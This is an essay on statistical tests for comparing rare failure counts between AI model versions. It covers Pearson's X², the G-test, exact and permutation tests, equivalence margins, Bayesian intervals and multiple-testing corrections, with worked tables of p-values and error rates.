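Ken Williams made this argument in a one-page note in 1976. He is not the D. A. Williams who published a correction to G that same year. Cahusac calls it a "killer argument" and takes it to mean that nobody should compute X² if even one cell breaks the condition O − E < E. According to the article in Research Features, Williams concluded that "there seems to be no reason for the continued use of Pearson's approximation". Brian Everitt used likelihood ratio tests throughout his 1992 textbook on contingency tables because of the note.

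The history of the rule of thumb is less clear. In 2012, Harremoës and Tusnády credited Dunning with summarising the usual recommendations: the chi-squared approximation is fine if each cell has at least 5 observations, and G is preferable to X² if any cell has more than twice the expected number. Harremoës repeated this for contingency tables two years later, again crediting Dunning.

The rule isn't in the paper cited for it. Dunning wrote that X² approximates G well when the variance of the count is above roughly 5, and showed that the two statistics differ sharply when a small sample has more events than a much larger one would predict. That is similar to the rule, but it includes no threshold at twice the expected count. Perhaps someone combined it with the fact that the series expansion of G diverges above that threshold.

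Later versions of the claim are stronger. Wikipedia's article *G test*, as archived in May 2022, replaces "preferable" with "always better" and marks the sentence as needing a citation. A genetics paper, *Niche harmony search algorithm for detecting complex disease associated high-order SNP combinations* (2017), has nearly the same sentence but omits the condition, so G is better "for some cell case", a phrase whose meaning is unclear.

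### What the series argument leaves open

X² would be a sound statistic even if it approximated G very badly and no series connected the two. Pearson derived it from the normal distribution in 1900. *USP* (Berrett and Samworth, 2021) also motivates it as the natural estimate of the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the real cell probabilities are from those expected under the null hypothesis.

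Like Hoey's argument for G, the series does not establish how closely either statistic follows the chi-squared curve. Cahusac's position is especially awkward because he also holds that G tests the proportions and X² tests the variance. If he is right, X² can hardly be faulted for failing to approximate G.

He also extends the argument to empty cells, where d/E is −1 and the Mercator series for the logarithm diverges. But G multiplies each logarithm by O, and after that multiplication the series for an empty cell is 2E(−1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + 1/20 + …), which converges to zero. An empty cell contributes exactly zero to G, so the series works there too.

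The argument also doesn't support Cahusac's advice to trust G in an imaginary medical trial. With 3 deaths in one group and 10 in the other, the expected count is 6.5 in each, and the larger count is only 1.5 times that. The series converges, from 3.79 to 4.00, so divergence can't be the reason to prefer p = 0.045 to p = 0.051.

In a variation on that trial, Cahusac takes the expected counts from an earlier, larger study, which predicts 8 deaths in one group and 12 in the other. He reports p-values of 0.062 from X² and 0.034 from G, and again prefers G. Again, no cell is above twice its expected count. Cahusac also uses one degree of freedom, but the table has two, because both rates come from outside the data and both counts can vary freely. This error matters more than the choice of statistic. With two degrees of freedom, direct calculation gives p-values of 0.17 for X² and 0.11 for G.

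The tests can disagree considerably even when no cell has more than twice its expected count. *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables* (2015) uses a table with 1 success in 10 against 5 in 10 to show how many p-values a single table can have. The largest ratio of observed to expected count in that table is 1.7. Direct calculation gives a p-value of 0.044 from the G-test, 0.051 from Pearson's test and 0.141 from Fisher's.

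Koehler and Larntz's simulations refute the claim that the G-test is always better when a cell holds more than twice its expected count. In their table of 1,000 cells, each with an expected count of 1, about 80 cells will hold three or more observations by chance alone. The rule would therefore choose the G-test practically every time, but in that table the G-test rejected a true null hypothesis 98% of the time.

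### When can a version exceed twice its expected count?

For a comparison of two versions with equal runs, the rule is idle. If there are F failures in total, each version's expected count is F/2. No version can have more than all F failures, and F is exactly twice F/2. So 0 against 5 doesn't trigger the rule, and neither does 0 against 50. (The cells for runs without failure never come near the threshold when failures are rare, because their observed and expected counts are almost equal.)

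More generally, a version with a share s of the runs has an expected count of sF of the F failures, so its observed count can be at most 1/s times the expected count. The rule can therefore apply only to a version with less than half of the runs. This happens when a team compares a short test of a new checkpoint with a long record of the old one, or compares three or more versions at once.

Cells with more than twice their expected count (E) mostly have a small E. Under a Poisson distribution, a cell exceeds 2E by chance 13% of the time when E is 0.62, 4% when E is 2.5 and 0.2% when E is 10. For tables with small expected counts, McDonald's Biostat Handbook recommends an exact test instead of the G-test.

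### A short test against a long record

Suppose the old version has failed 10 times in 10,000 runs and the new version has failed 3 times in 500. The new version has 1/21 of the total runs, so its expected count is 1/21 of the 13 failures, or 0.62. Its observed count is 4.8 times that.

Direct calculation for this result and its two neighbours gives:

| New failures in 500 runs | O/E | Pearson's test | G-test | Fisher's test | Mid-p value, doubled tail |
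|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 | 0.053 | 0.126 | 0.109 | 0.126 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 0.0019 | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 0.00003 | 0.0034 | 0.0035 | 0.0038 |

The G-test does very well, but Pearson's p-value is half of Fisher's in the first row, one-eleventh in the second and less than one-hundredth in the third. At a 1% significance level, a team would declare a regression after three failures using Pearson's test, but not using the G-test or Fisher's test.

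G works here because the long record nearly fixes the expected count. The expected count for 500 runs is 0.50 from the old version's rate alone, and pooling in the new version's three failures raises it only to 0.62. In the running example, pooling raises it from 0 to 2.5. Comparing a short test with a long record is therefore close to knowing the expected count in advance, which is the case where the evidence for G's p-values is strongest.

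If the old record had established a failure rate of exactly 0.1%, the true probability of three or more failures in 500 runs would be 0.014. The G-test would give 0.016 and Pearson's test 0.0004. Harremoës's rule of thumb is that this reasoning applies when one sample makes up no more than a tenth of all observations. The sample's count then follows almost the same binomial distribution as it would with a known rate, and the intersection property has been proved for binomial counts. The new version's 500 runs meet this condition, since they are about a twentieth of the total.

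The close match with Fisher's test depends partly on the convention for two-sided p-values, though. G's one-sided p-value is 0.011, about half of the exact 0.021. Using the chi-squared curve doubles it to include an equally extreme shortfall, but no such shortfall exists, because zero failures is the most likely result and the count can't go lower. The two errors cancel. An analyst who follows Yates and doubles the exact tail gets 0.043 from Fisher's test, and by that standard G's p-value is half what it should be.

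The mid-p value is the more natural comparison because G's one-sided p-value also tends to fall near the middle of each step. This helps explain why the two agree in all three rows.

None of this helps if there are very few failures. Suppose the old version has no failures in 1,000 runs and the new one has 3 in 500. The expected count for the new version is 1, so the observed count is three times the expected count, and by the rule we would again use the G-test. The G-test gives a p-value of 0.010, Pearson's test 0.014 and Fisher's test 0.037. Judged against Fisher's test, both approximate p-values are much too small, and the G-test's is further off.

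Both tests are more accurate when the total is allowed to vary. If both versions fail at the pooled rate of 0.2%, the true probability of a statistic this large is about 0.011 for G and 0.012 for X². The G-test is then slightly too ready to report a difference, and Pearson's test is slightly too cautious. Whether the total is fixed or varies, G doesn't have the clear advantage expected under the rule, even though O is three times E.

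### Five versions and three exact p-values

With more than two versions, choosing an exact test doesn't settle whether to use G or X². Suppose a team runs five checkpoints equally often and counts 6, 1, 1, 0 and 0 failures. Each expected count is 1.6, so the worst checkpoint has 3.75 times its expected count. The chi-squared curve with four degrees of freedom gives a p-value of 0.0034 for X² and 0.0074 for G.

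The exact calculation is easy to do by hand. If the checkpoints are equally safe and failures are rare, each of the eight failures is equally likely to belong to any of the five. That makes 5⁸, or 390,625, equally likely ways to allocate the failures. The p-value is the share of those allocations that are at least as extreme as the observed one, and the analyst has to say what "extreme" means. These are the six most lopsided kinds of division:

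| Failures per checkpoint, in any order | Allocations, for a given order | Allocations, all orders | X² | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 5 | 32.0 | 25.8 |
| 7, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 8 | 160 | 23.3 | 19.7 |
| 6, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 28 | 560 | 17.0 | 16.8 |
| 6, 1, 1, 0, 0 (observed) | 56 | 1,680 | 15.8 | 14.0 |
| 5, 3, 0, 0, 0 | 56 | 1,120 | 13.3 | 15.2 |
| 4, 4, 0, 0, 0 | 70 | 700 | 12.0 | 14.7 |

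All three rankings count the first four rows, which contain 2,405 allocations, as at least as extreme as the observed table. Ranking by X² counts only these rows, which gives a p-value of 0.0062. Ranking by probability, as R's version of Fisher's test does, also counts the fifth row, because that table is exactly as probable as the observed one. This raises the count to 3,525 and the p-value to 0.0090. G is larger for both of the last two rows than for the observed table, so ranking by G counts 4,225 allocations and gives a p-value of 0.0108.

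All three are exact p-values for the same data and the same null hypothesis, yet they fall on both sides of 0.01. The chi-squared test and the G-test both gave p-values smaller than the exact values for their own statistics. The G-test's 0.0074 is particularly misleading at a 1% significance level, because the exact test based on G isn't significant at that level.

The rankings differ because G gives empty cells more weight than X² does. A team that prefers X² because it mainly worries about a single bad checkpoint should say so before seeing the counts.

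Some software has an explicit setting for the statistic used to rank outcomes. bookdown's *4.5 G-Test* shows an exact multinomial test in R, which handles a single row of counts like this one. The function goes through 4,598,126 possible outcomes and is set to rank them by X².

### Should the statistic divide by E at all?

In *Chi-square and classical exact tests often wildly misreport significance*, William Perkins, Mark Tygert and Rachel Ward argue that dividing by expected counts near zero makes X² lose much of its power, because cells where almost nothing should happen contribute large amounts of noise. They recommend taking the root-mean-square of the undivided differences between observed and expected counts, computing its p-value by simulation, and using it alongside G. G involves the same division, but they object to this less because the logarithm reduces the effect.

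The statistician Andrew Gelman makes a similar complaint in a blog post on their work, *chi square fail when many cells have small expected values* (2011). He points out that simulation can supply the right distribution for a statistic but can't make a statistic useful if it is mostly noise. A reader called Scott commented that it would be less sensationalist to say that each statistic is more sensitive to some departures and less sensitive to others. That seems right, and for model versions it's possible to say which departures each statistic is more sensitive to.

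When all versions have the same number of runs, every failure cell has the same expected count, so dividing by it doesn't change the order of the tables. The root-mean-square statistic would therefore give a p-value of 0.0062 for the five checkpoints, the same as the exact test ranked by X².

With unequal runs it can matter enormously. Take two older versions with 10 failures each in 10,000 runs, and a new version with 3 failures in 500. The new version's expected count is 0.56, so it has 5.3 times its share. Direct calculation gives five exact p-values for this table, all with the total held at 23:

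| Statistic used to rank the tables | Exact p-value |
|---|---|
| X² | 0.019 |
| Probability of the table | 0.036 |
| G | 0.050 |
| Root-mean-square of the gaps | 0.37 |
| USP statistic | 0.45 |

The new version has 2.4 more failures than expected. That is a large gap when the expected count is about half a failure, but a version with 10,000 runs and about 11 expected failures will typically differ from expectation by that much. Pearson's statistic accounts for this by dividing each squared gap by the expected count. Without that division, the two gaps would count equally, and the new version's excess would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in the versions with many more runs. The defect in Pearson's test on such a table is its reliance on the chi-squared curve, which gives X² a p-value of 0.0043. The exact calculation removes that defect.

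The last row comes from Berrett and Samworth's USP (U-statistic permutation) test. Its statistic also starts from the sum of the squared, undivided gaps, then subtracts a small correction because the same data supply both the observed and the expected counts. Berrett and Samworth point out that when expected counts are small, a slight change in the table can change X² or G a lot.

The main example in the USP paper is a survey of 300 people, classified by marital status and education. Pearson's test gives a p-value of 0.0235, and the USP test gives 0.001, the smallest value possible with the number of simulations used. The table has 20 cells, with expected counts from 3.3 to 45, so it is not much like a table of rare failures.

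The theory behind the USP test doesn't carry over well to rare failures either. Berrett and Samworth measure the departure from the null hypothesis by D, the sum over cells of the squared difference between the true probability and the probability under the null hypothesis. They prove that the test reliably detects any departure for which D times the sample size exceeds some constant, and that no other test can improve on this rate. But D is tiny when failures are rare. For true failure rates of 0% and 0.5%, with 1,000 runs per version, D times the sample size is 0.0125. Reaching 1 would take 160,000 runs in total, which would produce about 400 failures, and the choice of test would then hardly matter.

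### Shuffling the labels

Larger tables can have too many possible divisions to list, so analysts usually estimate a Monte Carlo p-value from a random sample of them. The analyst pools all the runs, shuffles the version labels, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this many times. With 999 shuffles, the p-value is the rank of the real table's statistic among all 1,000, counting from the largest, divided by 1,000.

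Shuffling doesn't change the number of runs per version or the total number of failures, so it samples from the same distribution that Fisher's test uses. It works with any statistic and keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the chosen level, however small the counts are. Berrett and Samworth call it a well-known but "surprisingly rarely applied" fix for both Pearson's test and the G-test.

The number of shuffles matters when failures are few. With 999 shuffles, a p-value near 0.01 has a standard error of about 0.003, which is too large to distinguish the five-checkpoint example's 0.0062 from its 0.0108. With 99,999 shuffles, the standard error falls to about 0.0003.

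The result also depends on how ties are handled. If the real result is 0 failures against 5, about 62 of the 999 shuffles will also put all five failures on one version and so tie with the real table. Counting every tie against the real table gives Fisher's 0.062, within simulation error. Berrett and Samworth instead break ties at random. To be significant at the 5% level, the real table has to rank in the first 50 out of 1,000, and its place among the 63 tied tables is random. The same 0 against 5 would therefore be significant in about four out of five runs of the USP test. The randomised version of Fisher's test, which is not used in practice, behaves the same way.

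### Testing the checkpoint that stood out

A team that finds 6, 1, 1, 0 and 0 failures across five checkpoints will naturally want to test the first checkpoint against the other four. If the team had chosen that checkpoint before the evaluation, the p-value would be 0.0012, because a given checkpoint gets six or more of the eight failures in 481 of the 390,625 possible allocations.

But the team noticed this checkpoint because it had six failures, and would have been just as interested in any other checkpoint with six. The chance that at least one of the five has six or more is five times as large, or 0.0062. The exact test ranked by X² gives the same p-value, because a division of the failures is at least as extreme by X² exactly when some checkpoint has at least six.

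R Documentation's *g.test* recommends a G-test of each category against the sum of the others, with a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. This usually overstates the p-value a little because two categories can both stand out. Here the correction is exact, because two checkpoints can't both have six of the eight failures. With so few failures, an exact test is safer than a G-test, which gives a p-value of 0.0008 for the first checkpoint when the exact value is 0.0012.

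The rule about 2E can lead to the same mistake, because applying it means looking for a cell that stands out. In 28% of evaluations with eight failures across five identical checkpoints, at least one checkpoint has four or more failures, which is more than twice its expected count. If the team then ran Pearson's test on that checkpoint against the rest, without correcting for having picked it out, four failures would be enough for a p-value of 0.034. The team would wrongly report a bad checkpoint in that 28% of evaluations.

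## False alarms, missed regressions and what a non-significant result means

A team that compares versions at every release will sometimes report a difference between two versions that fail equally often, and sometimes miss that a new version is worse. The team can't work out how often it will make either mistake from the p-value for one table. To find out, we have to list all the tables that an evaluation could produce and apply each test to them.

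### How often each test errs

Suppose two versions have the same number of runs and three expected failures each, for example a true failure rate of 0.3% in 1,000 runs. Each version's failure count then closely follows a Poisson distribution, and so does the total, with an average of six. Once the total is known, the split between versions again follows a binomial distribution, like fair coin tosses. Zhu and Guo (2017), in *Familywise Error Rate Controlling Procedures for Discrete Data*, build some of their simulations of drug side effects the same way.

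For each total, this table gives the smallest number of failures on one version that makes the result significant at the 5% level:

| Total failures | How often | G-test | Pearson's test | Mid-p value | Fisher's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.9% | 3 | – | – | – |
| 4 | 13.4% | 4 | 4 | – | – |
| 5 | 16.1% | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |
| 6 | 16.1% | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 13.8% | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 8 | 10.3% | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
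| 9 | 6.9% | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 4.1% | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The false-alarm rate is the chance of each failure total multiplied by the chance that identical versions split it unevenly enough to give a significant result, summed over all totals. With seven failures in total, the G-test is significant for 7–0 and 6–1 splits, which identical versions produce 12.5% of the time. The other tests are significant only for 7–0, which happens 1.6% of the time.

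For power, suppose that the old version has one expected failure and the new one has five. The total still averages six, so the second column of the table stays the same, but each failure now has a five-in-six chance of belonging to the new version. Direct calculation over all totals gives:

| Test, at a nominal 5% | False alarms, with 3 failures expected from each version | Rises detected, with 1 and 5 expected |
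|---|---|---|
| G-test | 8.8% | 49% |
| Pearson's test | 4.7% | 37% |
| Mid-p value | 3.0% | 31% |
| Fisher's test | 1.2% | 20% |

The unconditional test ranked by X² is significant on almost the same tables as Pearson's test, so their error rates are almost the same. All the false-alarm rates fall when failures are even rarer. With one expected failure per version, they are 6.0%, 1.4%, 0.3% and 0.04%, in the order of the table.

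With 1,000 runs per version, even the most sensitive of these tests misses a fivefold rise about half the time, and Fisher's test misses it four times in five. Detecting such a rise reliably requires more runs, whichever test you use.

### What the extra detections cost

For a fixed total number of failures, all four tests rank the splits between versions in the same order, from even to completely lopsided. They differ only in how lopsided a split must be to count as significant, so we can start with the strictest test and see which splits each looser test adds. We count only significant results in which the new version does worse, because falsely reporting an improvement is a different kind of mistake.

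| Line | False regressions added | Real regressions added | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher's test | 0.6% | 19.7% | 32 |
| Loosened to the mid-p value | 0.9% | 11.0% | 12 |
| Loosened to Pearson's test | 0.8% | 6.5% | 8 |
| Loosened to the G-test | 2.1% | 11.9% | 6 |

Each loosening adds more false alarms per extra detection than the one before. Still, results that are significant only under the G-test are about six times as likely after a fivefold rise as after no change, so a team especially worried about missing regressions could reasonably act on them. That is a reason to use a looser threshold, which the team could adopt openly with any of the tests, but it doesn't make the G-test's p-values accurate.

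How loose the threshold should be depends on how bad each mistake is. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a rule. If deploying an unsafe model is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the developer should deploy only when the odds that the model is unsafe, given the data, are no higher than 1 to L.

In the example, if all k failures fall on the new version, that result is (5/3)ᵏ times as probable under the fivefold rise as under equal rates, because each failure has a 5/6 chance of falling there instead of 1/2. Suppose that one release in 20 brings such a rise. If a false alarm and a missed regression are equally bad, the team should hold the release at six failures against none. If a missed regression is ten times as bad, it should hold at two against none. This change in weighting lowers the threshold from six failures to two, whereas switching from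 Fisher's test to the G-test lowers it only from six to three.

In a safety evaluation, missing a regression is often worse than raising a false alarm, since a false alarm usually means another batch of runs and some days of investigation. That changes if reruns are expensive, or if alarms are so frequent that staff stop investigating them.

### One-sided tests and thresholds chosen in advance

A team that only wants to know whether the new version got worse can use a one-sided test, which ignores improvements. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use one in *When LLMs get significantly worse* because they only want to detect degradation in models that engineers have altered to run more efficiently. They also hold that a useful test must control its false-alarm rate, and they look for more power only among tests that do.

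One-sided Fisher p-values are half the two-sided ones when both versions have the same number of runs. The running example of 0 failures against 5 therefore becomes significant at the 5% level (p = 0.031). In the scenario above, a one-sided 5% Fisher test detects the fivefold rise 31% of the time instead of 20%, and raises a false alarm about a regression 1.5% of the time.

Switching to a one-sided p-value is riskier with the other tests. Pearson's test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.042 for three failures in the new version against none in the old. The G-test gives 0.048 for two against none, even though two failures would both come from the new version a quarter of the time if the versions were identical.

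The team has to choose the test, its direction and the significance level before it sees the counts. If it looks first and then tests whichever version did worse, a nominal 5% test becomes a 10% test.

With so few possible tables, the team can write the whole rule down as counts. For the one-sided Fisher test at 5%, with equal runs and up to ten failures in total, it would be to report a regression if:

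- there are five, six or seven failures and all of them come from the new version, or
- there are eight, nine or ten failures and at most one comes from the old version.

Nobody can argue afterwards about which p-value the software should have used.

### "No significant increase"

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, points out that a non-significant p-value is consistent both with equivalence and with too little data to see a difference. A non-significant test is therefore not enough to conclude that the new version is as safe as the old one.

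Two comparisons can both be far from significant and still differ in how large an increase they rule out. In one, the old version has one failure and the new version has three, in 1,000 runs each. Fisher's p-value is 0.62, and the exact 95% confidence interval for the new failure rate divided by the old one runs from 0.24 to more than 150. In the other, the counts are 50 and 55, in 100,000 runs each. The p-value is similar, at 0.70, but the interval runs from 0.74 to 1.65, so only this comparison rules out a doubling of the failure rate.

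Showing that two versions are about equally safe requires a different test. The team must first set a margin, the largest increase in the failure rate it would tolerate, and then check whether the whole confidence interval for the change lies below it. This is called a non-inferiority test, and it only rules out an increase larger than the margin. An equivalence test rules out large changes in both directions.

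Evaluators seldom do this. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. None had declared a numerical margin in advance. Singh also gives a formula for the number of items needed. For independent runs at a shared failure rate p and a margin m, with 80% power, it is:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / m²

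With a failure rate of 0.25% and a margin of 0.25 percentage points, which is enough to rule out a doubling, the formula gives about 4,900 runs per version. The formula suits a one-sided claim, but Singh uses it for equivalence in both directions. For that, 80% power requires 1.282 in place of 0.842, which means about 39% more items.

An equivalence margin has to suit the failure rate. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tests whether the software wrapped around a model changes its scores on safety benchmarks, using a margin of two percentage points. Four of 12 comparisons met it. One kind of software made a statistically significant difference overall that was still within the margin, so a result can be both significant and equivalent. *Safety Under Scaffolding* notes that two points mean different things at different baselines. For rare failures the margin would be too wide, because a version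 whose failure rate rose from 0.25% to 2.2% would pass as equivalent despite failing almost nine times as often.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) repeated a fairness audit of OpenAI's gpt-4.1 after a year, using nine contrasts between groups of founders. No single contrast changed significantly after correction for multiple testing. Equivalence tests ruled out a standardised change of 0.20 for five of the nine. The other four were inconclusive because the tests detected no significant change but could not rule out one of that size.

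### What zero failures rule out

The most extreme non-significant result occurs when neither version has any failures, and every test gives a p-value of 1. The true failure rates may still differ, because a version with failure rate p has probability (1 − p)ⁿ of completing n runs without a failure. For 1,000 runs, that probability is 5% when p = 0.30%. Any lower rate would produce no failures more than one time in 20, so 0.30% is the 95% upper limit on each version's failure rate.

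If n runs produce no failures, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate is approximately 3/n. Kaur credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For two test-set sizes Kaur reviewed, the exact limits are 0.57% for 520 runs and 0.14% for 2,100.

If each version has no failures in 1,000 runs, the new version's failure rate is at most 0.30%, with 95% confidence. The old version's rate can't be below zero, so the new version is at most 0.30 percentage points worse, with the same confidence. These results don't limit the ratio of the two rates, because the new version could fail a hundred times as often as the old one if the old one's rate is low enough.

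Kaur calculates how many independent runs a clean result needs before it says much about a harm of a given rate:

| What zero failures should achieve | Rate 1% | Rate 0.1% | Rate 0.01% | Rate 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most a 5% chance that a harm this common went unseen | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Tenfold shift in the odds, from this rate towards half of it | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
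| Hundredfold shift in the same odds | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

A harm that is ten times rarer requires ten times as many runs. Kaur compares these figures with eight widely used test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. Seven are big enough for the first row at a harm rate of 1%, but none is at 0.1%. If 100,000 runs is the practical limit, a clean result can't double the odds of safety for a harm rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. For such harms, Kaur argues, developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. Kaur calculated these figures from sample sizes and assumed harm rates, and didn't measure how often any model fails.

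Kaur doesn't think that clean results are worthless. If the suspected failure rate is 1%, seeing no failures in 520 prompts favours a rate of 0.5% instead. Seeing one failure does too, because we would expect about five at 1%. But with the same number of prompts and a suspected rate below about 0.13%, a single failure is stronger evidence for the suspected rate than a clean result is for half that rate.

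Comparing two versions takes far more runs than bounding the rate of one. To detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power, Kaur needs 3,679 prompts per version for a one-sided test and 4,670 for a two-sided one. By the same formula, a one-sided test for a fall from 0.1% to 0.05% takes about 37,000 per version. In both one-sided cases, the two versions have about 55 failures in total. A team can therefore plan around the number of failures it needs, then work out the number of runs.

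Precise estimates take even more runs. Kim, Gu and colleagues, in a summary of their paper *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), calculate that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error one-tenth of that rate takes about ten million runs. On families of arithmetic problems, they cut the number of runs by a factor of up to 156 by concentrating on inputs where the model was likely to fail. A team that can find such inputs gains more statistical power by concentrating on them than by choosing between G and X².

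### Reporting estimates instead

Some researchers would report confidence intervals instead of a verdict on significance, because an interval distinguishes evidence of little or no difference from too little data to tell. Bowyer and colleagues assume that evaluations need error bars and ask which kind to use when data are few.

One study simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. Intervals based on the normal approximation contained it too rarely. Even with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. For comparisons between two models, intervals derived from Fisher's test kept their guaranteed coverage, but 43.5% of them were infinitely wide with three questions per model, and 1.9% still were with 100.

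Bayesian intervals came closest to their stated level. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution of how plausible each failure rate is before seeing the data, and multiplies it by the likelihood to get the posterior distribution. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. The analysis can also give the probability that one model is worse than another, which a p-value can't. In the running example of 0 failures against 5, the probability that the new version is worse is 98.4%, calculated directly with uniform priors.

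The simulations somewhat favor the Bayesian intervals, because the main experiments drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the analysis used as its prior, which guarantees correct average coverage. When Bowyer and colleagues reran the experiments with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals for a single model were too wide, but this improved quickly with more data. But the fixed rates they tried were 50%, 80% and 95%, far from a failure rate of 0.25%.

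With rare failures, simple intervals can break down completely. These are two-sided 95% intervals for a version with no failures in 1,000 runs, by direct calculation:

| Method | Interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation or bootstrap | 0 to 0 |
| Clopper–Pearson (exact) | 0 to 0.37% |
| Wilson | 0 to 0.38% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.003% to 0.37% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | just above 0 to 0.25% |

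(The bootstrap resamples the observed runs, and resampling a thousand zeros gives only zeros. The exact limit is higher than the earlier 0.30% because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% for the upper end.)

*Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of interval on simulated score differences between model checkpoints. When every sampled difference was zero, bootstrap and Student's t intervals could collapse to a single point at zero, while methods that account for the full range of possible scores still gave intervals with some width. The paper therefore doesn't treat an observed variance of zero as proof that the true variance is zero. The simulations used score differences rather than failure counts, but the same problem arises when an evaluation records no failures.

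*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) also advises against the normal approximation and finds the main alternatives reasonable. The exact interval's coverage was almost always above 95%, and Wilson's was usually within 2.5 percentage points of that level. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes the exact interval because its lower limit is zero whenever no harmful output turns up. That is a problem for someone trying to prove that a model is dangerous, but the upper limit matters more for a release decision.

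### How much the prior decides

The usual objection to the Bayesian proposal is that the prior strongly affects the result when failures are few. Bowyer and colleagues chose a uniform prior so that the data would determine the error bars, but that prior isn't neutral, because it gives very little weight to rates below 1%. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the estimated rate is about 0.1% rather than zero only because of the prior.

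In the running example, the probability that the new version is worse is fairly stable across the standard priors. It rises from 98.4% to 99.3% under the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on failure rates near 0 and 1. Bowyer and colleagues also cite a 1969 result by Patricia Altham that Fisher's test matches a Bayesian analysis with extreme priors that lean in opposite directions for the two models. Those priors give a probability of 96.9%, which is 1 minus Fisher's one-sided p-value of 0.031.

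The data set no upper limit on the ratio of the new failure rate to the old one, because the old version never failed. The upper end of a Bayesian interval for this ratio therefore comes from the prior. For the 95% interval, it is about 240 under uniform priors and above 10,000 under the Jeffreys prior. The interval from Fisher's test runs from 0.92 to infinity, which better reflects what five failures can show.

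These priors also treat the two versions as unrelated and give no weight to the possibility that nothing changed. A team might instead believe that 19 releases in 20 don't change the failure rate and that the other one raises it fivefold, as considered above. Five failures in the new version and none in the old are (5/3)⁵, or about 13, times as probable after such a rise, so the probability of a regression is only 40%. Both 40% and 98.4% are correctly calculated from different priors, and the analyst has to defend the prior chosen.

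Teams that report intervals still need a decision rule. Bowyer and colleagues note that checking whether an interval contains zero is equivalent to a significance test, with the same assumptions. A team that blocks a release whenever the interval excludes "no change" is therefore still running a test, and its error rates matter just as much. Reporting the interval is useful because it shows readers how large a change remains possible after a non-significant result.

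### Many harm categories at once

Safety evaluations usually cover many kinds of harm, and each comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose a team compares two equally safe versions on 20 independent categories, with three expected failures per version in each. Given the false-alarm rates above, the chance of at least one significant difference is 84% with the G-test, 62% with Pearson's test, 46% with the mid-p value and 22% with Fisher's test.

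Sture Holm's 1979 procedure keeps the overall chance of at least one false alarm at or below 5%, if each p-value is valid. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 20 categories, the smallest must be at most 0.05/20, the next at most 0.05/19, and so on. The first p-value above its threshold is non-significant, and so are all larger ones. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied the procedure to all 36 pairings of nine models. Even with 14,042 test questions, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant.

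Holm's procedure is strict for rare failures. With 20 categories, its first threshold is 0.0025, which Fisher's test reaches only at ten failures against none. But R. E. Tarone noticed in 1990 that the correction can leave out many of these categories. *Significant Subgraph Mining with Multiple Testing Correction* (2014) explains why. The total number of failures in a category determines the smallest p-value that any split could produce. If that p-value is above the threshold, the category can never be significant, so it can't cause a false alarm and the correction needn't count it.

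Tarone's procedure looks for the smallest whole number K such that at most K categories could reach a p-value of 0.05/K. It then tests every category at 0.05/K. Suppose that, of the 20 categories, 15 have five failures or fewer, two have six, and three have eight or more:

- For K = 1, the threshold is 0.05. Five categories could reach it, which is more than one.
- For K = 2, the threshold is 0.025. Six failures can't do better than 0.031, so three categories could reach it, which is still more than two.
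- For K = 3, the threshold is 0.0167. The same three categories could reach it, so the search stops.

A category with eight failures against none has a p-value of 0.0078. It is significant under Tarone's procedure and not under Holm's.

The team may use the totals to decide which categories to drop, but it may not make that decision after looking at the splits. With the totals held fixed, choosing categories by their totals doesn't affect how failures split between identical versions. The smallest possible p-value must come from an exact test, because the chi-squared curve would make it too small.

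Zhu and Guo compare these procedures on nine types of skin reaction in a modified drug-safety dataset, with groups of 600 and 650 patients. Holm's procedure flagged none of them. Tarone's flagged the most lopsided type, with 13 cases against 3 and a p-value of 0.0098, because it corrected for only three tests instead of nine. Zhu and Guo's method also flagged a second type, with 8 cases against 1. For each observed p-value, their method adds up every type's probability of producing a p-value that small or smaller, so it uses all the attainable p-values instead of only the smallest. They also note that Tarone's original procedure can reject a hypothesis at a strict significance level but fail to reject it at a looser one, a flaw fixed in later versions.

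Mid-p values can also be combined with Tarone's idea. In a simulated example with 50 hypotheses, *Multiple Test Functions and Adjusted p-Values for Test Statistics with Discrete Distributions* (2014) reports four rejections with ordinary exact p-values and six with mid-p values. However, mid-p values do not guarantee the strict limit on false alarms that ordinary exact p-values do.

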